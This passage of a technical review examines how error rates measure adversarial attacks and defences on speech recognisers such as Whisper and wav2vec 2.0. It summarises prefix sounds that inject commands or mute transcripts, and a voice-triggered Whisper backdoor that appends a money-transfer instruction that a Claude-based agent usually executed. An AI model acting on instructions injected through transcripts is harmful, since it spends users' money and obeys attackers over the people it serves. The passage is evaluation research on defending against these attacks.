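| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 107% | 63.3% | 60% |

At a limit of 300, the mean CER is 1.11, or 111%, even though the attack failed on about 11% of the recordings. CER can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so high CERs from successful attacks can outweigh the failures. For example, three recordings with CERs of 20%, 90% and 220% have a mean of 110%, but only two of them count as successes. In the actual test, the recordings on which the attack failed had CERs between 0% and 50%, so the others must have averaged between 118% and 125%. DeepSpeech's transcripts must therefore often have been longer under attack than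 before.

The success rate can also change much more than the mean CER. On WaveNet, raising the limit from 300 to 400 increased the mean CER by about a quarter but the success rate by half. That would happen if many recordings had a CER just below 50% at the lower limit, where a small increase turns a failure into a success.

Neekhara and colleagues chose the 50% character error rate (CER) threshold so that nobody could deduce the original words from the new transcript, but a CER above 50% does not guarantee this. If the recogniser writes the command "Turn off the kitchen light" twice instead of once, the CER is 27/26, or 104%, and the attack counts as a success although every word is legible. If it writes "Turn on the kitchen light", the meaning is reversed, but the CER is 8% and the attack counts as a failure.

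### One attack, five figures

Semantic Gambit, which Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, disturbs live speech. The attacker cannot hear upcoming words, but a language model can often guess them. The recogniser first transcribes the opening of a recording, for instance one second. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, then continues the transcript by up to 15 tokens. A small network receives the opening sound, its transcript and the predicted words, and produces a perturbation for the next three seconds. Xie and colleagues trained this network against wav2vec 2.0.

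Their main result is a rise in WER from 2.05% to 35.63% at an SNR of 20 dB. It comes from 1,850 LibriSpeech recordings, with one second of listening and no delay before the perturbation starts. For the same setting, they also report several other figures:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| WER, pooled over all words | 35.6% |
| WER, averaged over sentences | 49.6% |
| Median rise in WER | 33 points |
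| Recordings whose WER rose by at least 10 points | 76.5% |
| Recordings whose WER rose by at least 100 points | 14.6% |

A reader could call this an attack that succeeds three times in four or one that succeeds once in seven.

The first two figures differ by 14 points because the perturbation lasts three seconds regardless of the recording's length. If it ruins eight words in a 10-word sentence and eight in a 30-word sentence, the individual rates are 80% and 27%, which average 53%, but the pooled rate is 16/40, or 40%. In the data, shorter sentences also had higher error rates under attack, with a median WER of 93.3% for sentences of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones. On clean speech, where there is no such pattern, the two averages agree to within 0.2 points.

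The length of the recordings also affects the success rate. Xie and colleagues tested the same network on Common Voice, where recordings last about five seconds on average, so the perturbation often covers more than half of the speech. On this dataset, 98.3% of recordings gained at least 10 points and 85.5% gained at least 100. Common Voice is also harder for this recogniser even without an attack, so length is probably only part of the reason.

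The 35.6% also depends on the assumption that the attacker can compute a perturbation without delay. Xie and colleagues found that this computation took 0.66 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent on the language model, so a real attacker would need a delay. With a delay of one second, which leaves enough time, the WER was 18.9%. Under the same conditions, a version of the network that received only sound reached 14.5%, and a universal perturbation, which needs no computation during the speech, reached 17.2%. Predicting the words thus adds much less in a live attack than the main result suggests.

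Correct predictions may also not be what makes the attack strong. When the researchers replaced the language model's guess with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words, the WER without a delay fell from 35.6% to 23.5%. They trained a separate network for each setting, and the results vary irregularly. With one second of listening, delays of 0, 0.5 and 1 second gave WERs of 35.6%, 16.3% and 18.9%. Some of this variation may come from chance in the training. The 95% confidence interval they give for the sentence average, 47.3% to 51.9%, reflects differences between recordings and would not capture variation from training.

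### The stretch of audio behind the numbers

Xie and colleagues calculate the SNR over the three seconds they perturb. A 12-second recording of steady loudness contains four times as much speech energy as those three seconds, while the energy of the perturbation stays the same. The SNR over the whole recording is therefore about 26 dB instead of 20 dB, so a paper that used the whole recording could report a quieter perturbation for the same audio.

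The WER in their main result, by contrast, covers the whole recording, including the parts the attack did not alter. In a test of transfer to HuBERT, the pooled WER over whole recordings was 19%, while the median WER within the perturbed three seconds was 56%. The median better describes what happens to the words under the perturbation, and the pooled WER better describes what is left of the transcript.

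A universal perturbation is also louder relative to the speech when the recording is quiet. Neekhara and colleagues report perturbation levels averaged over recordings, so some of their successes may have come from quiet clips in which the perturbation was easier to hear than the average suggests.

### Three aims and three measures

In GhostPrefix, Liu and colleagues add a short sound before the speech for three purposes, and no single measure suits all three. The attacker computes the sound once for each recogniser and purpose.

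In the prompted mode, the recogniser should output a phrase chosen by the attacker, "Give me a wrong answer", and then transcribe the speaker correctly. The search minimises the loss on the phrase followed by the clean transcript. In the targeted mode, the recogniser should output only "OK Google, browse to evil.com", whatever the speaker says. The untargeted mode aims for as many errors as possible, and its search maximises the distance between internal representations. On the largest Whisper model, this gave a word error rate (WER) of 103%, compared with 16% when the search instead raised the loss on the clean transcript.

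An ordinary WER would misrepresent the prompted mode because it would mainly reflect how long the speaker talked. Liu and colleagues played the sound to a voice assistant that uses Whisper, just before someone asked "What's the capital of the United States?" The assistant treated the inserted phrase as part of the question and answered "Albuquerque, New Mexico". The phrase adds five words to a seven-word question, so the WER against the true text is 71%, although the recogniser transcribed every spoken word correctly. Before a 50-word sentence, the same phrase would give a WER of 10%.

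Liu and colleagues therefore use two measures for this mode. They count the attack as successful if the transcript begins with the phrase. They also compute the post-prefix WER, which compares the text after the phrase with the clean transcript. A low value is good for the attacker, because a transcript that otherwise looks normal attracts no suspicion.

| Mode | Measure | Recognisers | Average result |
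|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | transcript begins with the phrase | 13 | 97.6% |
| Prompted | post-prefix WER | 13 | 8.2% |
| Targeted | transcript matches the target exactly | 8 | 94.4% |
| Untargeted | WER | 8 | 118% |

The paper's stated average for the targeted mode is 93.4%, but its eight individual results average 94.4%. The targeted and untargeted results cover only encoder-decoder models and systems with a language model as the decoder. The five CTC models appear only in the prompted mode, so the four rows do not all cover the same recognisers.

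The average post-prefix WER combines two very different results, about 15% on the six Whisper models and about 3% on the other seven recognisers. On the Whisper models, the inserted phrase therefore also disturbed roughly one word in seven of what followed. In a test of different prefix lengths, Liu and colleagues also list a much lower success rate under a stricter criterion, which seems to require that the rest of the transcript is unchanged. With a one-second sound, Whisper base transcripts began with the phrase 98.7% of the time but met the stricter criterion only 34.6% of the time. For wav2vec 2.0 base, the rates were 94.2% and 46.1%.

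The untargeted average is hard to interpret for a different reason. All six Whisper models had WERs between 99.7% and 103.4%, which could mean that the transcripts were empty or that they were full of wrong words. The two other models raised the average with WERs of 151% and 181%, which must come from extra words. Liu and colleagues call the reference the true text in one place and the clean transcript in another, so it is unclear which they used, but this makes little difference when error rates are so high and the recognisers are accurate.

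The usual loudness limits do not apply to this attack, because the sound plays before the speech, not over it. The sound's duration matters instead. On the base wav2vec 2.0, the prompted attack worked 92% of the time with a sound of 0.75 seconds, 8% of the time with 0.5 seconds and never with 0.25 seconds.

For tests through a loudspeaker, Liu and colleagues shaped the attack sound to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. The prompted mode succeeded 91.5% of the time and the targeted mode 89.5%, with the loudspeaker 10 to 20 centimetres from the laptop in the indoor tests. The reported SNRs of 12.6 to 25.1 dB compare the attack sound with the original notification or horn, not with speech. A higher SNR did not make the sound more convincing, as listeners rated its naturalness at 2.4 out of 5 when the SNR was 25.1 dB and 2.9 when it was 12.6 dB. They rated genuine recordings at 4.1.

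### Scoring only the words that should change

An attacker may want to change a single word and leave the others alone. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) studied this in *You Are the Trigger* using a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model. The trigger is one person's voice, here the actress Judi Dench's, so the attack adds no perturbation to the audio. They retrained Whisper to reverse the meaning of her sentences by adding or removing "not", and to transcribe everyone else correctly.

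Adding one word to a 20-word sentence produces a word error rate (WER) of 5%. The recordings had no human transcripts, so Krčo and colleagues used a larger Whisper model's transcripts as the reference. The two models already disagreed on about 11% of the words before any tampering, so the change they wanted to measure was smaller than this existing disagreement.

They therefore checked only the place where the negation should change and ignored the rest of the transcript. By this "edit-site" measure, the backdoor worked in 35.0% of Dench's recordings and fired in 1.6% of other people's. The original model, without the backdoor, scored 3.4% on Dench's recordings, a rough indication of how often ordinary errors are counted as successes. The denominator excludes sentences that the negation rule cannot change, so the 35.0% does not apply to everything she says.

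An edit-site score ignores the words outside the edit site, which makes it sensitive but also hides damage that could expose the attacker. On three standard test sets, the retrained model's word error rate (WER) on ordinary speech rose from 3.5% to 6.3%, from 6.7% to 19.7% and from 12.5% to 20.4%. Evaluations should therefore report WER alongside an edit-site score, just as they should report post-prefix WER alongside the success rate of a prompted attack.

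The same paper reports another result that depends on its denominator. In a second version of the backdoor, the model ends the speaker's transcript with an added instruction to transfer money, and a separate AI agent then reads the transcript. The instruction appeared in the transcripts of 93.2% of Dench's recordings. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus carried out the transfer for 82.3% of the transcripts it received, all of which contained the instruction. If those transcripts were typical, the transfer rate over all her recordings would be about 77%.

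### Why a defence needs two error rates

A defence against a targeted attack should both keep the attacker's sentence out of the transcript and restore the speaker's words. For example, if someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the attacker's target is "open the front door now", the transcript should read "turn off the kitchen light".

| | Transcript | WER to the true text | WER to the target |
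|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | open the front door now | 100% | 0% |
| Defence A | learn often a chicken flight | 100% | 100% |
| Defence B | turn of the kitchen light | 20% | 100% |

The two defences are equally good when judged only by WER against the target, but WER against the true text alone makes defence A appear to have no effect, even though it stopped the command. A WER of about 100% against the target is normally the best a defence can achieve, because even a perfect transcript shares few words with an unrelated sentence.

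In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) report both rates, and a third for clean speech, since a defence can also harm ordinary transcripts. They attacked 100 LibriSpeech recordings with 500 steps of targeted PGD, limiting the change to each sample to 0.01. Their attacker knew each defence and computed gradients through it. The defences use a denoiser (a network meant to remove the perturbation before the audio reaches the recogniser), further training on attacked recordings, or both, and all of them add faint random noise.

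| Defence | Clean WER | Under attack, to the true text | Under attack, to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 97.8% | 40.7% |
| Denoiser | 4.6% | 94.1% | 55.4% |
| Recogniser trained on attacks | 5.0% | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Denoiser and recogniser trained together on attacks | 5.2% | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Only the denoiser trained on attacks, through the recogniser | 5.7% | 25.4% | 100.1% |

The last two defences both remove practically all of the attacker's sentence, but the first of them still leaves more than half of the speaker's words wrong, too many for anyone to rely on the transcript. The second leaves about one word in four wrong. Its advantage shrank when the attacker's perturbation limit was ten times as high, which makes the perturbation very noticeable. The WER to the true text then rose to 82.8%, although the WER to the target was still 93.2%.

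These results are four years old. Two newer studies of defences each report only one of the two rates for attacked speech. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, the 2026 defence that picks a number format at random, compares attacked transcripts only with the target. When the CTC model trained with 32-bit numbers ran in a random format, 38.9% of the attacked sentences missed the target, and the WER to the target was 10.9%.

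The triangle inequality gives a rough idea of the missing rate. If the target and the true text have the same length and share no words, a transcript within 10.9% of the target must be at least 89% away from the true text. Real sentences share words such as "the", so the actual bound is somewhat lower. For Whisper, 43.8% of the sentences missed the target. The remaining 56.2% matched the attacker's text exactly and were therefore almost entirely wrong. So the random format often prevents an exact match with the attacker's sentence, but it cannot have restored most of the speech.

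The same paper also uses the WER in a detector that needs neither reference. The detector transcribes each recording in all three number formats and averages the WERs between the transcripts, which are nearly identical for clean speech but often differ more for attacked speech. Given one attacked and one clean recording, it ranked the attacked one as more suspicious about 92% of the time for that CTC model. When the attacker optimised for all formats at once, a similar test on German speech gave 48%, no better than guessing.

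Prescott and colleagues studied untargeted attacks, which have no target text, so they only needed to compare transcripts with the true text. As a defence, they tried to remove the perturbation by passing the audio through a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into a short code and rebuilds it. At a perturbation limit of 0.001, a codec called Mimi reduced Whisper's WER under attack from 38.5% to 8.9%, and ordinary MP3 compression reduced it to 19.6%. On wav2vec 2.0, however, MP3 added more errors than the attack had, raising the WER from 10.1% to 17.5%.

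In those tests, the attacker did not know about the codec. The researchers also varied how finely the codec represents the sound, and a medium setting seemed best because it removed much of the perturbation and kept most of the speech. That advantage largely disappeared when the attacker took the codec into account. Another common way to simulate an informed attacker is to compute gradients as if the codec left the audio unchanged, but this made the defence look stronger than it was. An error rate for a defence therefore means little unless the paper also explains what the attacker knew and how the attack computed its gradients.

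### What a comparable report has to state

In Semantic Gambit's main result, the attack raised the pooled WER of a large wav2vec 2.0, measured against the true text, from 2.05% to 35.63%. The test used 1,850 LibriSpeech recordings of at least four seconds, with an SNR of 20 dB over the three disturbed seconds and no delay. Another group would need all of these details to compare its own attack, because leaving any out would allow a different number for the same attack. A report of a success rate also has to state the threshold and whether it applies to the WER itself or to its rise. A report of a targeted attack has to give both the exact-match rate and the WER to the target. All of these measures also need a control with random noise at the same level.

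Semantic Gambit can only be tested on recordings long enough for both the listening time and the perturbation, so settings with longer listening times use fewer and longer recordings. This makes it hard to tell whether the attack gets weaker because of the longer listening time or the longer sentences.

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by publishing, for every recording, the true text, the clean transcript, the transcript under attack and the SNR. Readers could then compute the WER or CER with either reference, any threshold and either average. They cannot do this from summary figures alone, because a mean CER of 111% and a success rate of 89% do not show how the errors are distributed across the recordings.

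## What kinds of error do attacks cause in recent recognisers?

A WER counts the wrong words but doesn't show what the recogniser wrote instead. Suppose four attacks on "turn off the kitchen light" lead to these transcripts:

| Transcript | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| learn often a chicken flight | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| thanks for watching this video | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
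| the correct command, written twice | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

Counting each of the three types of edit distinguishes silence and repetition from the other two cases. Even the average transcript length helps. A transcript has $N - D + I$ words, so it is shorter than the reference when deletions outnumber insertions and longer when the reverse is true. But edit counts cannot distinguish the garbled second transcript from the third, which is fluent but unrelated to the speech.

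Hallucinations, meaning text with no basis in the audio, have to be found by reading the transcripts. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, to compare transcripts from 20 recognisers with the true text and label each one as correct, an ordinary error or a hallucination. The hallucination error rate is the share of recordings labelled as hallucinations. Whisper large-v3 turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you.", which has a WER of 100% and counts as a hallucination. A smaller Whisper turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", which has a WER of 75% but does not count as a hallucination, because the wrong words still sound like the right ones. Both adversarial perturbations and ordinary distortions, such as white noise and changes of pitch, raised the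 hallucination error rate.

### Attacks on privately trained models

Nafez and colleagues created adversarial audio using public models and tested it on further-trained versions of them, covering both encoder-decoder and CTC models. The further training used roughly 26 to 36 hours of speech each in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The SNR of the adversarial audio was at least 27 dB. The table shows the WER of the further-trained models, averaged over the three languages. MMS is a CTC model from Meta that covers more than 1,000 languages.

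| Recogniser | Type | Clean | Under attack | Under attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | encoder-decoder | 15.6% | 93.4% | 27.5% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | encoder-decoder | 15.7% | 83.4% | 26.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | CTC | 18.3% | 100.4% | 31.4% |
| MMS | CTC | 15.9% | 93.1% | 26.4% |
| Average | | 16.4% | 92.6% | 27.8% |

The defence, called TransferBreaker, changes the further training. For each recording $x$ with text $y$, it minimises

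$$L(x, y) + 4\,L(x+\delta,\, y) + 2.5 \cdot \frac{1}{d}\,\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\|_2^2$$

The first term is the usual loss on clean speech and the second is the loss on attacked speech. The third pulls $h_t$, the internal representation of the attacked recording in the model being trained, towards $h_b$, the unchanged public model's representation of the clean recording. Each representation has $d$ values. Half of the perturbations come from the public model, which the expected attacker would also use. The other half follow a mixture of both models' gradients.

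Ordinary adversarial training, which builds every perturbation on the model being trained, lowered the average WER under attack only to 42.8%. TransferBreaker also reduces accuracy on clean speech less, with a WER of 18.9% compared with 20.3% for ordinary adversarial training. It works less well against an attacker who knows about it and trains a similar model with the same method. In Polish and Portuguese, perturbations built on such a model gave WERs between 37% and 49% on the three recognisers tested.

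### Loops, inventions and fragments

Nafez and colleagues argue that the type of error depends on how the recogniser produces text. Whisper's decoder generates each token partly from its own earlier tokens, so a perturbation that corrupts the encoded speech can cause a loop in which each repetition makes the next more likely. The decoder can also use learned language patterns to generate a fluent sentence unrelated to the audio. They therefore call Whisper's errors "insertion-dominated".

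A CTC model has no such feedback, so Nafez and colleagues expect mostly substitutions and deletions from it, and attribute WERs above 100% to words breaking into pieces. A single wrong space splits a word in two, which counts as one substitution and one insertion.

They give an example of each type. In the Portuguese example, the speaker says "O comboio chegou à estação com dez minutos de atraso" (the train arrived at the station ten minutes late). Under attack, Whisper writes "Legendas pela comunidade Amara.org. Obrigado por assistir" (subtitles by the Amara.org community, thank you for watching). None of the ten spoken words survives, and the transcript has seven words. The shortest alignment has seven substitutions and three deletions, so the WER is 100% with no insertions. The example illustrates invented text well but does not fit the label "insertion-dominated".

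In the Polish example, a CTC model turns "zbiory były obfite" (the harvests were plentiful) into "z biory ble o bfte". The three words become five fragments, none of them correct, so the WER is 167% (three substitutions and two insertions). The CER is only 33%, because the transcript differs from the 18-character original by six character edits. The WER is much higher than for the Portuguese transcript, although a Polish speaker could probably guess most of the sentence, while nothing of the Portuguese sentence is left.

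The average error rates give some support to the proposed mechanisms, but less to the labels. These are the averages over the three languages under attack:

| Recogniser | Public model, WER | Public model, CER | Further-trained, WER | Further-trained, CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 143.4% | 85.0% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 148.3% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 42.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 114.7% | 61.5% | 100.4% | 52.9% |
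| MMS | 137.4% | 71.7% | 93.1% | 48.4% |

On the public models, the CER is higher for Whisper than for the CTC models, as expected if Whisper replaces whole sentences while CTC models break up words but keep many of their letters. The difference disappears on the further-trained models, perhaps because the transferred attack is too weak there to make Whisper's decoder produce text entirely unrelated to the audio.

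Only the part of a WER above 100% has to come from insertions. Whisper's highest average, 164.2% on Arabic, requires at least 64 insertions per 100 words, but the other 100 errors could all be substitutions and deletions, which would make insertions a minority. The highest WER in the comparison, 171.0%, belongs to a CTC model, MMS on Portuguese, and requires at least 71 insertions per 100 words. Nafez and colleagues support their account with examples but give no counts of each type of edit, so it is unclear which type is most common in either kind of model.

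The number of frames limits the length of a CTC model's output, but the limit is too high to matter much. At 50 frames a second, the output for three seconds of audio could contain 75 one-letter words separated by spaces. If the reference sentence had ten words, the WER would be 750%.

The words Whisper hallucinated in the Portuguese example are typical of its output when nobody is speaking. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) reports that Whisper produced text in 40.3% of about 300,000 transcriptions of sounds without speech. Only 9.1% of these hallucinations contained loops, and 1,270 stock outputs accounted for two thirds of them. A perturbation may therefore work by causing the decoder to process speech as non-speech, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

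The decoder's language modelling can also protect Whisper. Xie and colleagues suggest this is why their perturbations, built on wav2vec 2.0, barely changed the transcripts of a small Whisper model. A decoder that favours sensible sentences can correct a slightly damaged sound, but it may replace the whole sentence when the damage is severe.

### The language detector

Unlike CTC models such as wav2vec 2.0, Whisper uses tokens for the language, the task and the end of the transcript. Each token is a single choice that affects the entire transcript. For an attacker, changing one is much like changing an image classifier's label, and it can ruin a sentence without attacking each word separately.

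The multilingual versions of Whisper detect the language unless the user sets it. Olivier and Raj used targeted PGD to make the detector choose English, Tagalog or Serbian for recordings in seven languages, with 100 sentences per language. The attack took 30 steps, compared with up to 2,000 to force a chosen transcription, and the SNR was 45 dB. On the medium-sized Whisper, the WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which are rare in Whisper's training data. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, it could reach 75% or more. For Italian and English, which are much more common in the training data, the WER rose by 16 to 60 percentage points.

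Olivier and Raj scored this attack by the WER against the correct transcript. This combines how often the detector chose the wrong language with how badly Whisper transcribes speech once it has the wrong language. The share of recordings detected as the attacker's language would measure the first directly. The WER also does not show what kind of error occurred. If Whisper wrote Armenian speech phonetically in Latin letters, every word and character would count as wrong, although an Armenian speaker could read the sentence aloud. Olivier and Raj had to read the transcripts to identify the kind of error, and for the rarer languages they found a mostly nonsensical mix of the true language and the attacker's.

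Where everyone speaks the same language, the operator can prevent this attack by setting the language in advance, because Whisper then does not run the detector.

### The end marker

An attacker can also make Whisper stop before it has written anything. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, computed a sound of 0.64 seconds to play before the speech. They maximised the probability that the end marker is the first token after the control tokens, over a set of training recordings:

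$$\max_{s}\ \prod_{j} P\big(y_1 = \text{end} \mid s \oplus x_j\big)$$

Here $s$ is the added sound, $x_j$ is a training recording and $\oplus$ means that one plays after the other. No sample of the sound could exceed 0.02, so it was quieter than normal speech. A separate sound was computed for each of eight Whisper models, from the smallest to the medium size.

The attack counts as successful if the transcript is empty. On new recordings of read English, it succeeded in 97.8% to 99.7% of cases, while a random sound of the same length had no effect. The average length of the transcripts fell from about 18 words to less than one. On three other English datasets, including TED talks and television programmes, at least 92% of the transcripts were empty.

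The WER is of little use for this attack because an empty transcript always scores exactly 100%. For the medium-sized model, the average would be about 99%, and an attack that turned every sentence into gibberish of the same length would score much the same. For the few recordings that Whisper still transcribed in part, the WER does help, provided that it is split by type of error:

| Model | WER | Insertions | Deletions | Substitutions |
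|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 88.4% | 0.4% | 85.4% | 2.3% |
| Whisper medium | 50.8% | 2.7% | 43.8% | 2.9% |

The three parts add up to slightly less than the totals in the paper. The reference is the transcript without the attack. Almost all errors are deletions, so the attack shortened these transcripts and left the remaining words nearly intact. The recordings were unusually long. On the medium model, their transcripts averaged 43 words without the attack and 25 with it.

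Raina and colleagues also used gradients to measure how strongly the first token depended on each part of the audio. When the attack worked on the medium model, the first token was more than 20 times as sensitive to the added sound as to the speech. When the attack failed, the token was more sensitive to the speech.

The opposite case is a recording without speech, where any text in the output is an error. The WER is undefined here because the correct transcript is empty, so calculating it would mean dividing by zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) instead checks whether Whisper outputs any text. Raina and colleagues use a similar check to find empty outputs.

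How well the muting sound works depends on whether the model is doing the task for which the attacker computed the sound. When the multilingual models translated speech into English instead of transcribing it, the sound still muted the smallest model in at least 94% of cases, but it muted the medium-sized model in only 10% to 51% of cases, depending on the language.

### The task instruction

Whisper can translate speech into English as well as transcribe it. An attacker normally can't change the control token that sets the task. *Controlling Whisper* (Raina and Gales, 2024) showed that a sound added before the speech can override this token, so that Whisper translates even though the operator has asked for a transcript. Raina and Gales found the sound by maximising the probability of the text Whisper would have written in translation mode. Liu and colleagues later used a sound in the same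 position to insert or force chosen phrases.

They tested three versions of the sound on the medium-sized Whisper. The weak one lasts 0.64 seconds with samples of at most 0.02, and the middle one has the same length but can be ten times as large. The strong one lasts 5.12 seconds with a limit of 2.0, which is practically no limit on a scale from −1 to 1. These are the results for French speech:

| Mode and attack | WER to the English reference | BLEU | Probability of English |
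|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, no attack | 115% | 0.4 | 0% |
| Transcription, weak | 91.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Transcription, middle | 79.4% | 11.0 | 62.4% |
| Transcription, strong | 57.6% | 17.5 | 98.2% |
| Translation, no attack | 55.3% | 17.4 | 100% |

BLEU, a standard score for translations, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Higher scores are better. The last column comes from a program that identifies the language of a text. Raina and Gales also used COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality.

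The WER in this table is hard to interpret. The reference is a human translation, so a lower WER means a more successful attack. Even a complete success leaves the WER at about 55%, because one sentence has many good translations. If the reference were the French words, the WER would be high for every successful attack, whether the English text was a good translation or nonsense.

Under the middle attack, Whisper translated some recordings completely into English and transcribed the others in French as usual. The average WER of 79.4% doesn't show this split, because it could also mean that most transcripts became somewhat more English. We can check the split against the table. If 62.4% of the recordings had the WER of ordinary translations and the rest that of ordinary French transcripts, the average would be $0.624 \times 55.3 + 0.376 \times 115 = 77.7\%$, close to the actual 79.4%. The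 same calculation gives 89.4% for the weak attack and 56.4% for the strong one. The share of recordings that come out in English is therefore the most informative single measure.

The language detection program cannot detect extra words that the attack adds to a translation, but an insertion count can. The strong attack made Whisper write English for more than 95% of German, Russian and Korean speech, but these translations were worse than those produced without an attack. Raina and Gales compared the two sets of translations and counted each type of difference. They found 6.7 insertions per 100 words for French but 32.7 for Russian. Part of the reason is that the attack made Whisper add "however, it is clear that" to the start of the translation for 167 of the Russian recordings, compared with one recording without the attack.

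### Changing the speech features

The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which alters speech features and resynthesises the audio, does not need control tokens, and its loss leaves them out. With $E$ for the encoder, here WavLM, and $V$ for the vocoder, the attacked recording is

$$x' = V\big(E(x) + \delta\big), \qquad \|\delta\| \le 0.1\,\|E(x)\|$$

The limit applies to the features, so the waveform may change a lot. The attack uses 50 steps to lower the probability of the correct text, with penalties for abrupt changes in the features and for added high frequencies. On 999 recordings of read English, it raised the WER of Whisper small from 4.8% to 75.4%. Without the part of the loss that attacks the recogniser, the WER was 6.6%, so the vocoder did not cause the errors by itself.

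The human transcribers' WER of 5.47% was close to Whisper's rate on the clean recordings. Ten volunteers judged the clean and attacked clips indistinguishable in 86% of pairs. In a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, the WER was 78.2% for attacked recordings and 7.5% for clean ones.

The comparison with the muting attack shows how little the WER on an undefended model says about an attack's strength elsewhere:

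| Attack on Whisper small | No defence | Adversarial training | Noise removal by AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Muting sound | 99.5% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Changed features | 75.4% | 71.3% | 70.9% |

Muting causes the higher WER on the undefended model, but either defence removes almost all of it. These defences are designed to counter a signal added to the waveform or a sound placed before it, and the feature attack produces neither. Further training on audio with changed features might work better, so the 71.3% does not show that adversarial training in general must fail. The results also do not split the error rates by type, so they do not show whether Whisper garbled the words or invented new ones.

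### Speech tokenizers and speech language models

In many recognisers built on a large language model, a speech tokenizer first converts the audio into units that the language model can process. T-SemAttack, a perturbation by Zhang and colleagues, targets this conversion. It disturbs four representations at once: those of a speech tokenizer, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder, and a simple description of the spectrum. The researchers then test it on recognisers that they did not use to find the perturbation.

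The table shows the WERs on English recordings of many speakers. The average SNR was 17.6 dB for the attack and 15.2 dB for random noise, so the random noise was louder than the attack.

| Recogniser | Clean | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.0% | 1.7% | 37.4% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 1.4% | 3.9% | 103.9% |
| FireRed-ASR | 5.9% | 11.0% | 65.4% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.0% | 2.1% | 63.8% |
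| iFlytek (commercial) | 1.9% | 3.5% | 71.7% |
| Doubao (commercial) | 3.0% | 2.7% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe (commercial) | 1.9% | 9.8% | 49.5% |

Zhang and colleagues built the attack on HuBERT and Whisper, and the paper's average of 81.9% includes both. Without them, the average is 60.2%, which better describes how well the attack transfers. On Chinese speech, the results range from 6.3% on Doubao to 144.6% on VibeVoice-ASR, so recognisers with a language model behind the tokenizer can differ widely in robustness.

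Attacks made Whisper's transcripts highly inaccurate while changing its encoder's output only moderately. On a single-speaker dataset, the similarity between clean and attacked speech in the encoder's last layer was 0.85, where 1 means no change in direction, but the WER was 111%. For HuBERT, the similarity fell to 0.08 and the WER was 157%. These results fit the idea that Whisper's decoder turns damaged input into larger errors.

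Zhang and colleagues also tested general speech language models, which can answer questions about a recording as well as transcribe it. The WER of Qwen2-Audio rose from 3.0% to 97.3% on the single-speaker English recordings. On Chinese speech, the error rate was 79.3% for Qwen2-Audio and 81.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The average error rate over 11 combinations of model and dataset was 58.3%.

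For question answering, another language model graded the answers to 100 samples from a public benchmark. The average grade over four models fell from 7.58 to 5.48, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 7.81 to 5.89. These drops are much smaller than the error rates might suggest. The recordings differ from those in the transcription test, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a model can also answer well despite getting many words wrong if it recognises the few that matter.

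The perturbation is audible. Zhang and colleagues compare it to background noise in a café or street, and they aim to keep the recordings usable, not to hide the attack. Twenty listeners rated the sound quality at 3.0 out of 5 and how well the spoken content matched the original at 4.3. Removing the noise afterwards helped only partly. VibeVoice-ASR still had a WER of 37.8% with a modern denoiser and 21.6% with AudioPure, the best defence tested.

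## Does a higher error rate mean a more harmful attack?

Suppose that two attacks on "turn off the kitchen light" lead to these transcripts:

| Transcript | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| turn on the kitchen light | 20% | 7.7% |
| turn of the kitchin lite | 60% | 19% |

The second attack caused a higher error rate on both measures, but most people could still work out the command from its transcript, "turn of the kitchin lite". The first attack's transcript, "turn on the kitchen light", is the opposite of what the speaker said, and a reader couldn't tell from the text that it was wrong.

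### The case for edit distance

An edit distance depends only on the two texts, the normalisation and the weight given to each type of edit, so anyone can reproduce it years later. A measure that relies on a language model is less stable, because the model's owner can change or withdraw it.

Edit distance is also a suitable measure when an attacker only wants an unusable transcript. Nafez and colleagues mention several reasons to want one, such as escaping moderation, keyword search or audit logs. When an attack leaves as few words intact as theirs did, which words survive usually matters little. For keyword search, spelling can matter more than meaning. A search for "kitchen" finds the reversed command but misses "kitchin", so the error rates rank the two transcripts correctly for an attacker who wants to escape that search.

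### Errors that matter and errors that can be repaired

The usual objection to the WER is that it gives every word the same weight. In *Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric*, Kim, Le and colleagues (2021) give the example of "set an alarm for 7 am", for which the transcripts "set a alarm for 7 am" and "cancel an alarm for 7 am" both have a WER of 16.7%. *Semantic Distance* (2021) shows the same problem across two sets of transcripts that both have a WER of 7.44%. A program that picks out names scored 0.747 on one set and 0.590 on the other, where 1 is perfect.

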